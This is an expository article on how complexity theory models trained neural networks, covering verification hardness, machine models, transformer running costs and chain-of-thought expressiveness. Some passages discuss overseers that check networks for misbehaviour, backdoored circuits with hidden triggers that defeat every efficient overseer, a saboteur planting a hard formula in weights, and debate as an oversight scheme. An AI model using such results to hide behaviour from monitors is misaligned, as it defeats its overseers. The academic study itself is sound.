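# Polynomial-time machines as a model of trained neural networks in impossibility arguments about AI

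## The assumption that an AI policy runs in polynomial time

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the input gets longer. Researchers have used it to prove theorems about artificial intelligence, for example that no efficient procedure can certify every AI system as safe, or that no efficient system can perform some task. Trained neural networks are messy, with billions of numbers running on particular chips, so the proofs replace them with a simpler mathematical object. This is usually an abstract machine whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input, or a circuit whose size is bounded in the same way. How far the conclusions apply to real systems depends on how well this object matches them, and on which of the matching properties the proof uses.

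An overseer is any algorithm that inspects, tests or filters an AI system. Suppose an overseer receives all of a neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) and must decide whether any input makes the network misbehave. The network has a single output, which is 1 when it misbehaves. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* cites this problem as provably hard, and the proof is short.

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over true-or-false variables, such as "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", true. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly for all long formulas. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute such a formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, "a or b" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1).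 The network needs only one neuron per clause and one more to join the clauses, so a formula with a thousand clauses becomes a network with 1,001 neurons. It outputs 1 on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. An overseer that could quickly and correctly determine, for every network, whether some input of 0s and 1s makes it output 1 would therefore solve SAT quickly, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

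The proof constructs its network by hand from an arbitrary formula instead of training one, and it requires the overseer to handle every network built this way, at every size. "The network" is therefore a variable that ranges over an infinite class. Whether the theorem is relevant to a particular chatbot depends on how that chatbot is related to the class.

### Definitions

A policy is the rule, fixed after training, that an AI system uses to turn what it has seen so far into its next output or action. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, writes it as a function π: X → Y from inputs to outputs. A chatbot's policy takes the conversation so far and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The input length, n, is the number of bits or tokens the policy reads. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, equates n with the context window,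 the most text a language model can take in at once, which he puts at about a million tokens for leading models.

The length n of an input is the number of symbols used to write it, not its magnitude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, a binary numeral of 60 digits denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most n^c steps for some constant c. Euclid's algorithm does, because it finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers in a number of steps proportional to their number of digits. Trial division, which looks for a factor by trying every smaller number, does not, because its number of steps is proportional to the number itself and so grows exponentially with the number of digits. P is the class of problems that a single program can solve in polynomial time,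 and it includes testing whether two numbers share a factor.

What counts as a step depends on the machine. The standard one is the Turing machine, an abstract computer with a finite program and a tape that it reads and writes one cell at a time. To compare the first and last letters of a book, it must move through every cell between them. A random-access machine (RAM) can read or write any memory cell in one instruction, so it can compare the two letters in a few steps, as a real computer would. *Modeling running time*, a textbook chapter, proves that each machine can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so P is the same class for both.

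A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length, and a circuit family has one circuit for each length. The chapter's example is a short program that loops over its input to find out whether the number of 1s is odd. For three-bit inputs, writing out the body of the loop three times gives a circuit with no loop. Doing the same for other lengths gives a uniform family, meaning that one program can produce the circuit for every length. In a non-uniform family, the circuits for different lengths may be unrelated. Such a family can answer whether program number n halts, where n is the length of the input and its contents are irrelevant. No Turing machine can answer this for every n, but a non-uniform family can because, for each n, the correct circuit either always outputs 1 or always outputs 0.

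The same thing can be described in terms of advice, which is extra information that a machine receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's length. In the halting example, one bit of advice per length is enough. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, or equivalently, that polynomial-time machines can solve with a polynomial amount of advice. It contains all of P and, as the halting example shows, some problems that no program can solve. Fortnow treats the weights of a trained network as advice.

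NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does some input make this network misbehave?" is in NP because anyone given such an input can check it by running the network. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such a witness. "Is this network safe on every input?" is in coNP because one harmful input refutes it, though a short proof of safety may not exist. A reduction is an efficient translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, like the step from formula to network above. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. These labels imply difficulty only if P differs from NP, a hardness assumption that is widely believed but unproved.

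The worst-case running time of an algorithm is the longest it takes on any input of a given length, while the average-case running time is its average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Trial division immediately finds a factor of half of all large numbers, because half of them are even, but it is impractically slow on the product of two large primes. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017) introduces an algorithm for checking ReLU networks, proves that the task is NP-complete, and warns of poor worst-case performance. It then applies the algorithm to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

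Aaronson describes an average-case version of the overseer's problem that Paul Christiano raised at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. A network maps 2n bits to n real numbers. If its weights are random and each output is as likely to be negative as positive, a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability of roughly 2^−n, so about 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs should do so. A network with no such input would be a remarkable coincidence. Christiano conjectures that a short, checkable witness can distinguish such networks from random ones with high confidence. Aaronson doubts this and suspects that the reason for the coincidence would usually be inscrutable.

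### Containment, expressiveness and reachability

The match between real networks and the polynomial-time class can fail in three places. One is containment, or whether the class includes every real network. In a network with a fixed stack of layers, each layer is a batch of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so one can count the operations before the input arrives. But for a single network with a single context window, that count is one number, and "polynomial" describes how running time grows with input size. To place the network in P or P/poly, one has to imagine a family around it, with longer windows and perhaps larger models, and specify how the family grows.

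Expressiveness is the question of whether the networks people build can compute everything in the class. Even if every network is a polynomial-time machine, some polynomial-time machines may have no equivalent among those networks. Fortnow puts the depth of frontier models at about a hundred layers, which is shallow for a general polynomial-time computation. He relies on the models' ability to write out intermediate reasoning, or to write and run code, to make up the difference.

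Reachability is whether training produces the members of the class on which a proof relies. An architecture may be able to express a function that no feasible training run would find, and Fortnow ends his paper with an example. A network that stored the secret key of a cipher such as AES in its weights could decrypt messages without error, so the perfect policy is in the class. But an efficient training procedure that found this policy from a large set of encrypted messages paired with their originals would have broken the cipher.

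A theorem of the form "no polynomial-time policy can do X" applies to real networks as long as they run in polynomial time, even though the class also includes policies nobody could build. A theorem of the form "no efficient overseer can handle every polynomial-time policy" depends on the particular hard policies that the proof constructs. If real networks cannot express those policies, or training never produces them, an overseer might still handle every network that occurs in practice. In the SAT argument, networks can express the hard policies because the proof builds them out of ReLUs, but whether training would produce them is an open question. There is no evident reason why training on ordinary data would make a network encode a hard formula, although a saboteur with access to the weights could insert one.

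### Arguments that use the model

The assumption is most often used to argue for limits on verification. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model the AI system as a polynomial-size Boolean circuit and the overseer as a polynomial-time algorithm that must notice when an input activates a hidden trigger. Under cryptographic hardness assumptions, they prove that some circuits defeat every such overseer. Yao makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, based on a proof that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete and on several other arguments. The coNP-completeness result does not establish this, because Yao assumes an architecture flexible enough to realise any Boolean function on a large finite set of inputs and requires guarantees in the worst case. The result therefore leaves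 open how hard it is to check the policies that training produces.

Other authors use complexity theory to argue about what AI can do at all. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the limit they invoke and separates claims that a model could not represent some ability from claims that it could not learn it. This distinction is close to the one between expressiveness and reachability, and he finds that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning. One of his cases is a published proof that training cannot produce human-level AI. According to Guerzhoy, it establishes only that some efficiently sampleable functions are unlearnable, not that human language is one of them.

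Fortnow's main theorem is a sounder kind of capability limit. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. Fortnow proves that any policy in his version of P/poly that predicts the generator's output at least as well as uniform guessing must be almost identical to uniform guessing. Since this holds for every policy in the class, applying it to real networks requires only that the class contain them.

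Guarantees for oversight schemes usually model the human as a polynomial-time machine. In debate, the best-known scheme, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. If both play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One such problem is determining who wins a suitably bounded board game from a given position. A polynomial-time machine is an odd model of a person, because multiplying two billion-digit numbers is in P and no human will do it, whereas SAT is NP-complete and most people can solve a formula with five clauses. Aaronson raises a different worry, that such theorems require a mathematical statement of what is to be verified, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice".

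### Alternative models

Polynomial time is one of several possible assumptions about an AI policy, and the choice affects how hard the policy is to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on verification, whose difficulty ranges from NP-complete for ReLU networks to undecidable for general programs, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

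Undecidability results come from modelling AI systems as unrestricted Turing machines. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of computable functions and considers whether an algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary Turing machine, if its function lies in the set. By Rice's theorem, no such algorithm exists unless the set is empty or contains every computable function. But these machines may run forever, while a network with a fixed number of layers always stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that the question is decidable for such networks but intractable. An overseer can in principle try all 2^n inputs of n bits. The polynomial-time model removes the undecidability but keeps the gap between that exhaustive search and any feasible computation.

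A few impossibility results do not depend on running time. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of an instance by the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any fixed, sound verification system, there is a complexity threshold above which the system cannot certify compliant instances, however fast the computer.

Real-valued networks treat inputs and internal values as exact real numbers. Much of the verification literature uses this model to ask whether a network maps every point of one region into another. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that answering this question is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A harmful input may be a poor witness if writing it down takes too many digits. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes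 a repair to the proof that deciding whether such an input exists is in NP. The witness instead records which ReLUs are active, and a linear program checks whether a matching input exists. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses unlimited precision to encode an assignment of truth values in a single real input between 0 and 1. It builds a network whose output reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and never drops below 1/2 if it is not. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that networks of width four, applied repeatedly, are Turing-complete, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine. Physical chips round every number to a fixed precision, so constructions that need ever more digits do not transfer to them directly.

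A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it can check whether a string has an even number of 1s but not whether it has as many 1s as 0s. The model is realistic in that any physical computer with b bits of memory is, strictly speaking, an automaton with at most 2^b states. But it is seldom useful, because 2^b is astronomically large even for a small computer and the model ignores whatever structure the program has.

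Constant-depth circuits model a single pass through a network more closely than polynomial-time machines do when the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The usual class is TC0, the problems solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that can include majority gates. Multiplying two n-bit numbers is one such problem. TC0 lies inside P/poly, so any limit on all polynomial-size circuits also applies to TC0. But a hard case that a proof builds from a deep circuit may lie outside TC0.

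## Turing machines, random-access machines and circuits compared

Turing machines and random-access machines (RAMs) can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown, so the choice between them rarely matters for a theorem about AI policies, and much the same is true of circuits. But the slowdowns are large enough to invalidate some finer comparisons, and the equivalence fails under one careless definition of a RAM.

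### What each simulation costs

Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, define a RAM as a finite program that works on an endless row of registers, each holding an integer of any size. It can copy, add and subtract numbers, test whether a number is positive, and use the contents of one register as the address of another. Because the numbers can be enormous, they measure the time an instruction takes by the length of the numbers it handles. Adding two 50-digit numbers counts as taking about fifty times as long as adding two single-digit numbers.

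They compare this RAM with a multitape Turing machine, which has several tapes, each with its own head. The Turing machine cannot jump directly to a register, so it lists the address and contents of every register used so far on one tape and scans the list for the one it needs. Suppose the RAM's total charge is T. The number of symbols each instruction adds to the list is at most a constant multiple of its charge, so the list's length is at most a constant multiple of T. The RAM executes at most T instructions, and the Turing machine simulates each with a few passes over the list, so the simulation takes at most about T² steps. If every instruction is charged one unit regardless of the length of its numbers, the bound rises to T³. An addition can at most double the largest number, so after T instructions the list may contain up to about T registers of about T bits each, or about T² symbols.

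Simulating a Turing machine on a RAM takes less extra time than the reverse. The RAM can store each tape cell in its own register, and because a cell's address has about log T digits, simulating T steps takes about T log T time. Katajainen, van Leeuwen and Penttonen (1988), in *Fast simulation of Turing machines by random access machines*, reduced this to T plus a small term that depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output.

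Turning a Turing machine into a circuit is harder because a circuit's wiring is fixed, while the position of a machine's head at a given step may depend on the input. One solution is to build gates for every tape cell at every step, which takes about T² gates for T steps, since the machine can reach about T cells in that time. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, reduced the number to about T log T by using oblivious machines, whose heads make the same movements on every input. For example, a search that always reads a table to the end, even after finding the right record, is oblivious, but a binary search isn't, because where it looks next depends on what it has just read.

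Their construction moves the tape contents instead of chasing the head. To simulate a block of 2^j steps, the circuit shifts the contents so that the head's position lies near a fixed origin, simulates half the block, shifts again, simulates the other half and then undoes both shifts. The head cannot travel more than 2^j cells during the block, so the shifts need only about 2^j gates. Each half-block works in the same way on a smaller scale. If L(j) is the number of gates for a block of 2^j steps, then

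L(j) = 2L(j − 1) + c·2^j

for some constant c. There are j levels of halving, and the shifts at each level cost c·2^j in total, so L(j) is about j·2^j, which is T log T when T = 2^j. For a million steps, and leaving constants aside, that is about 20 million gates instead of a trillion. The depth of the circuit, the longest chain of gates from input to output, is proportional to T.

Together, the two simulations turn a RAM computation with running time T into a circuit of roughly T² log T gates. A RAM can simulate a circuit by evaluating its gates one at a time, though for a non-uniform family it needs each circuit's description as advice.

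### Multiplication in a single step

Cook and Reckhow left multiplication out of their instruction set. A RAM that can multiply numbers of any size at unit cost is far too powerful. Squaring 2 repeatedly gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. After k squarings the number is 2^(2^k), which takes 2^k + 1 bits. Forty squarings produce a number that fills about 137 gigabytes. Cook (1983) points out in *An Overview of Computational Complexity* that after a hundred, all the world's storage media could not hold the result. Repeated addition does not cause this problem, since k doublings of 2 give a number of only k + 2 bits.

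Such long numbers let a machine do exponentially many small computations at once. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" has four truth assignments. The values of x under these assignments form the string 0011, and those of y form 0101. Applying "or" to the strings bit by bit gives 0111 for the first clause, and the second clause gives 1110. Combining these with "and" gives 0110, whose 1s mark the satisfying assignments. With n variables the strings have 2^n bits, but a machine can build them quickly by multiplication, because multiplying an m-bit string by 2^m + 1 puts a second copy beside the first. A RAM that could multiply and apply these logical operations to numbers of any length in one step would therefore solve SAT in a polynomial number of steps. Hartmanis and Simon proved in 1974 that such a machine can solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

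Measuring each operation's time by the length of its integers removes the trick, because the last of k squarings alone then takes about 2^k steps. Cook describes a more popular rule, which counts each operation as one step but forbids unreasonably large integers, for example by bounding their magnitude by a polynomial in the input size. This rule matches real hardware more closely, because a processor multiplies numbers of certain fixed widths in one instruction and needs several instructions for longer ones.

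Neural networks use numbers with particularly few bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek stores most of the weights of its V4 models in four bits each. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster at peak than they multiply two eight-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it. For a policy with such numbers, the two cost rules differ by at most a modest factor. Addresses get longer only slowly as the input grows, and 20 bits are enough to number a million tokens.

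### Two theses about reasonable machines

*The problem of space invariance for sequential machines* (Slot and van Emde Boas, 1988) concerns the invariance thesis, which holds that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. In practice the thesis serves partly as a definition of "reasonable". For example, a RAM that can multiply numbers of any size in one step violates the thesis unless P equals PSPACE, so theorists classify that machine as unreasonable and keep the thesis.

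The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can compute. The extended Church-Turing thesis adds that the Turing machine needs at most polynomially more time. A proof from axioms about what an algorithm is establishes the extended thesis for sequential, deterministic, non-interactive algorithms. As a claim about every computer that physics allows, the extended thesis is an empirical conjecture, and quantum computers are the main reason to doubt it. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors integers in polynomial time, and no known classical algorithm does.

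Policies running on large quantum computers might therefore fall outside P/poly. A theorem that no polynomial-time policy can do some task would then need a hardness assumption that also holds against quantum algorithms. For instance, Fortnow's result on predicting pseudorandom generators would not apply to a quantum policy if the generator's security rested on the difficulty of factoring. Arguments about verification would change less, because no known quantum algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time. The general quantum speed-up for exhaustive search reduces 2^n trials to about 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. Today's language models run on classical chips, so none of this affects whether the polynomial-time class contains them.

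Analogue hardware, which represents numbers as voltages or light intensities, would be a more serious threat to the polynomial-time model if it could store exact real numbers. One exact real number can hold unlimited information, so operating on it in one step would raise the same problem as counting multiplication as one step however long the numbers are. But physical devices are noisy. If noise hides everything beyond the first ten bits of a voltage, a digital machine can imitate the device using numbers of about that length and random bits for the noise. Such analogue chips could use much less energy and time without taking a policy out of the polynomial-time class. To take a policy out of that class, a device's precision in bits would have to grow much faster than any polynomial in the input length.

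### The running cost of a published transformer

One can check by counting whether the class contains a given language model. Most language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step compares each token with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of information from them, and a feed-forward step then processes the result separately for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step is divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights a token uses are called the active parameters.

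GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, is a convenient example because it uses ordinary attention. According to the report on its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), GLM-4.5 has 92 layers of width 5,120 and 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Each layer has 96 attention heads, which make separate comparisons in parallel using vectors of 128 numbers.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) sets out the usual way to count a transformer's multiplications, each paired with an addition. Every active weight enters one multiplication per token, which makes 32 billion. The output layer, which scores all 151,552 tokens in the vocabulary, adds 151,552 × 5,120, or about 0.8 billion. Attention also has a cost that depends on position. For each earlier token, each head spends 128 multiplications on the comparison and another 128 on the weighted average. Over all heads and layers this comes to 2 × 128 × 96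 × 92, or about 2.26 million multiplications per earlier token. A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one, so the total is roughly

C(n) = 3.3 × 10^10 · n + 1.1 × 10^6 · n².

This is a polynomial of degree two. At a thousand tokens the linear term makes up about 97% of the count. The two terms are equal near 29,000 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the total is about 1.5 × 10^16, with the quadratic attention term making up more than three-quarters. The count omits normalisation, the choice of experts and the exponentials that turn comparisons into attention weights. None of these raises the degree. For example, there is one exponential for every 256 attention multiplications.

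The n in this formula includes any text the model writes and then reads back. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 99,000 needs as much computation as the formula gives for a 100,000-token text, so its running time is polynomial in the prompt length only if the output length is too. The formula also requires the weights to stay the same as n grows, which makes the circuit family uniform, with 355 billion numbers stored in its single program.

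Newer designs mostly reduce the quadratic term. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens its larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, mainly because it compresses the record of earlier tokens before attending to it. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, only 24 of the 93 layers attend to the whole preceding text, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The other 69 use linear attention, which carries forward a summary of fixed size. In the update K3.1 Pro, each of those 24 layers attends to at most 2,048 selected positions, though the component that selects them must still score the earlier positions.

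*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that the memory K3 needs for its record of earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, at 22.9 gibibytes per million tokens. All these models have running times between linear and quadratic in n, well inside the polynomial-time class.

The same model can require quite different amounts of computation as a RAM and as a circuit. A RAM looks up only the experts that a token needs, although, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, all of them still have to be in memory. This lookup is not oblivious, so the most direct circuit contains every expert for every token and discards most of the results. Its linear term therefore depends on total parameters instead of active ones. That multiplies the term by about 11 for GLM-4.5 and about 27 for Kimi K3, whose model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8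 trillion. Such factors don't affect a theorem about polynomial-size circuits.

### When polynomial slack matters

Polynomial slack is the difference in running time that a theorem ignores when it treats all polynomial overheads as equal, and it can be enormous. Squaring GLM-4.5's step count at 100,000 tokens, as Cook and Reckhow's simulation may require, gives about 2 × 10^32 steps. A Turing machine taking 10^18 steps a second would need nearly seven million years. This doesn't affect a theorem that separates polynomial from exponential time. But a monitor that takes a tenth of the policy's running time and one that takes the cube of it are both polynomial-time overseers, though only the first is practical.

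The slack can also undermine a theorem that compares an overseer with a policy only slightly slower than itself. Suppose someone proves that a policy takes n³ steps on a multitape Turing machine and that no such machine can predict its output in fewer. Real overseers run on hardware that resembles a RAM. Simulating T steps of a RAM may take a Turing machine T² steps, so the proof rules out only RAM overseers that take fewer than about n^1.5 steps. An overseer that takes n² steps might still succeed, even if the policy needs n³ on the same hardware.

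How much extra time an overseer's opponent needs also depends on the machine. Cook and Reckhow prove that a RAM can solve some problem within time T₂ that no RAM can solve within T₁, provided that T₁ becomes negligible relative to T₂ as inputs grow. The proof builds a program that treats its input as the code of another program, runs that code for as long as the limit allows, and gives the opposite answer. A RAM can therefore solve more problems in n² steps than in n²/log log n. The best theorem for multitape Turing machines at the time needed a gap wider than a factor of log n. An overseer that must predict every policy with slightly more time than it has will therefore fail on some of them. The policies that defeat it are peculiar, and Cook remarks that the functions in such proofs all seemed contrived.

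Small changes to a machine can even remove a limit. Cook recounts a theorem by Alan Cobham about Turing machines that read their input with a single head. When such a machine recognises a palindrome of N symbols, the product of its running time and memory must be at least proportional to N². With a second reading head, the machine can finish in 2N steps with a fixed amount of memory. Multiplication time also depends on the machine. In 1983 the fastest known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers on a multitape Turing machine took somewhat more than n log n steps, while a machine devised by Arnold Schönhage, which can rearrange its own storage, needed only about n. Cook concluded that either multiplication was easier than people had thought or "Schönhage's machines cheat". A theorem about overseers that run in nearly linear time therefore has to specify the type of machine.

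Some results concern the number of steps that must happen one after another, not the total amount of work. Solving a time-lock puzzle, for example, means squaring a number k times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N each time. The remainders stay short, so the total work is modest, but nobody knows how to do the squarings in parallel without the factors of N. Some results on the limits of filtering a model's inputs rely on such puzzles.

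A transformer does a great deal of work in few sequential steps. GLM-4.5 performs 1.5 × 10^16 multiplications on a 100,000-token text, and most of them can happen in parallel. Adding 100,000 numbers in pairs takes 17 rounds, and a layer needs perhaps a couple of hundred rounds of arithmetic, so one pass over the text takes about 20,000. Limits on constant-depth circuits apply to networks because of this shallowness. Simulating a network on a Turing machine and converting the machine back into a circuit would lose it. The machine would evaluate the gates one at a time, and Pippenger and Fischer's construction would turn its long run into a circuit whose depth is roughly the number of steps in the run.

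## What a transformer can compute in one pass and over many steps

What a network can compute depends first on how many digits its numbers can have. With unlimited digits, a network with a fixed number of neurons can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved this for recurrent networks whose weights can be any real numbers. A recurrent network feeds its outputs back in as inputs at the next time step. Given exponential time, these networks can solve any problem, but in polynomial time they can solve exactly the problems in P/poly.

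The extra power comes from information stored in a weight. If all programs are numbered, a weight w can record which ones halt. Its nth digit in base 4 is 3 if program n halts and 1 if it runs forever. When the first digit is 1, w lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and when it is 3, w lies between 3/4 and 1. A neuron that computes 4w − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 therefore outputs b = 0 for the digit 1 and b = 1 for the digit 3. The network then replaces w with 4w − 2b − 1, which deletes the first digit and moves the others up one place. In round n, b is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs forever, which no Turing machine can compute for every n.

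The network reads one digit of the weight per round, so in n^c rounds it can use only the first n^c digits. In polynomial time, a weight with infinitely many digits therefore gives the network no more power than polynomial advice would. In exponential time, the network can read one digit for each of the 2^n inputs of length n, and those digits can hold a complete table of answers for any problem.

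Finite precision removes this power. A base-4 digit takes two bits, so a 16-bit weight can store only eight answers. Rational weights don't help, because the digits of a rational number eventually repeat and an ordinary program could generate them. Recurrent networks with rational weights are as powerful as Turing machines, up to polynomial differences in running time. But they need outputs with more and more digits, because the network stores the contents of a tape in the digits of one neuron's output. A chip that rounds every output to 16 bits would lose the tape's contents after a few steps.

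Theorems about transformers therefore state how the precision grows with the input length n. The usual choices are a constant number of bits or a number proportional to log n, which is a small multiple of 20 bits for a million tokens.

### One pass through the layers

A circuit family in the class AC0 has constant depth and polynomial size, and its AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Such circuits can test whether two strings are equal by comparing corresponding bits in parallel and combining the results with one AND gate. They provably cannot determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s, or whether it has more 1s than 0s. TC0 adds the majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. With majority gates, a constant-depth circuit can count, and can add, multiply and divide long numbers.

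*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed how to turn a transformer into a TC0 circuit. The construction limits each token's hidden vector, the list of numbers that the layers update for that token, to c·log n bits in total. A vector of that length has only 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible values, so a circuit can tabulate any function of it. One AND gate detects each possible value, and for each output bit an OR gate combines the AND gates for the values where that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates at the bottom, the table has depth three, however complicated the function is.

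In each layer, a table computes how strongly one token attends to another, for every pair of tokens. For each token, a circuit of majority gates adds up these scores. More tables divide each score by the total and multiply the other token's vector by the result. Majority gates then add up the weighted vectors, and a last table applies the feed-forward step. All tokens go through these steps in parallel. If adding n numbers takes depth D, a layer has depth 9 + 2D, and a transformer with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d. GLM-4.5 has 92 layers, so its depth is 831 + 184D, regardless of the text's length.

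The tables are only a proof technique. A hidden vector in GLM-4.5 has 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each, or 81,920 bits in total, so a table of its possible values would need 2^81,920 rows. Real chips instead use multipliers, which are also shallow circuits.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that a single pass stays in TC0 even when every number has polynomially many bits. The hard part is adding n numbers whose sizes may differ enormously. Chiang's circuit sorts them into blocks of similar magnitude, adds each block exactly, and takes the largest block sum as the answer. If that sum lies exactly on the boundary between two roundings, the sign of the next-largest sum determines which way to round.

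Less precision does make a difference. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single pass with a constant number of bits stays inside AC0, because a rounded sum eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant bits, a running sum of ones gets stuck at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the general fact that every floating-point format has a number k such that, when a network adds numbers in increasing order, copies of the same number beyond the kth leave the sum unchanged.

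The proven bounds also depend on when the network rounds. Chiang assumes that it computes a sum exactly and then rounds once, whereas real hardware usually rounds as it goes. For logarithmic precision with rounding after every addition, Li and colleagues proved the TC0 bound only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, and left the floating-point case open. The computation is in P either way, because a Turing machine can simulate both kinds of rounding in polynomial time.

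Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than P, so the weakness of a single pass with logarithmic precision is a conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a single pass cannot exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size, or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar generates the sentence. Chiang gives the example of formulas such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)". In one pass, a transformer can check that the brackets match, but it cannot evaluate every such formula if TC0 is smaller than the class of logarithmic-depth circuits.

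Transformers with constant precision provably cannot compute parity in one pass, because they can compute only functions in AC0, and parity is not one of them. But this limit applies only when the text is so long that a count over its tokens can exceed what the number format can hold. Hardware often accumulates sums in 32-bit numbers, where a count that goes up by one stops increasing at about 16.8 million. The leading models accept only about a million tokens, so logarithmic precision probably describes them better.

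The term "constant depth" can mislead in a similar way. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, but its steps can be computed in parallel. Each symbol acts on the automaton as a table from old states to new states, and two neighbouring tables combine into one. Combining them in pairs reduces a million tables to one in 20 rounds. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses this idea to build transformers that simulate any automaton in one pass, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A network with 92 layers could use four layers for each of the 20 rounds. So although TC0 probably excludes some automata, the exclusion need not apply to any text that a current model can read.

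### Writing intermediate steps

Each token a model writes becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass, so each token can add a full stack of layers to the longest sequence of dependent operations. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much this adds to what a transformer can compute, as a function of t, the number of tokens written before the answer.

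Simulating a transformer on a Turing machine gives upper limits on what it can compute. If the prompt has n tokens and the model writes t more, it makes n + t passes, each looking back over at most n + t tokens. The simulation takes about (n + t)² steps, up to logarithmic factors. It can also use little memory, by storing only the t written tokens and recomputing everything else. These limits hold for any transformer with logarithmic precision.

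A chain of thought of about log n tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute in one pass. If each token is a single bit, there are only n possible chains of log₂ n tokens. Li and colleagues point out that a circuit can try all of these chains in parallel, discard every chain that contains a token the model wouldn't have written, and read the answer from the one that is left. This takes constant depth, so the model stays inside AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision. The argument has little bearing on a real model, since 20 tokens from GLM-4.5's vocabulary can form more than 10^103 different chains.

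With about n tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem that a multitape Turing machine solves in linear time, including simulating any automaton, but it cannot solve problems that need much more than quadratic time. With about n² tokens, it can determine whether one point in a network of one-way streets is reachable from another, which a single pass probably cannot do for networks of every size. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P, and with unlimited tokens it can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs.

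"Exactly P" combines two claims, and the first is better supported because it needs fewer assumptions. The first claim is that such a transformer can solve only problems in P, which follows from the imitation argument for ordinary architectures as well as idealised ones. The second is that it can solve every problem in P, which relies on three idealisations: attention must divide equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignore the rest, a token must not attend to itself, and a layer must be able to normalise a chosen part of its input instead of the whole vector.

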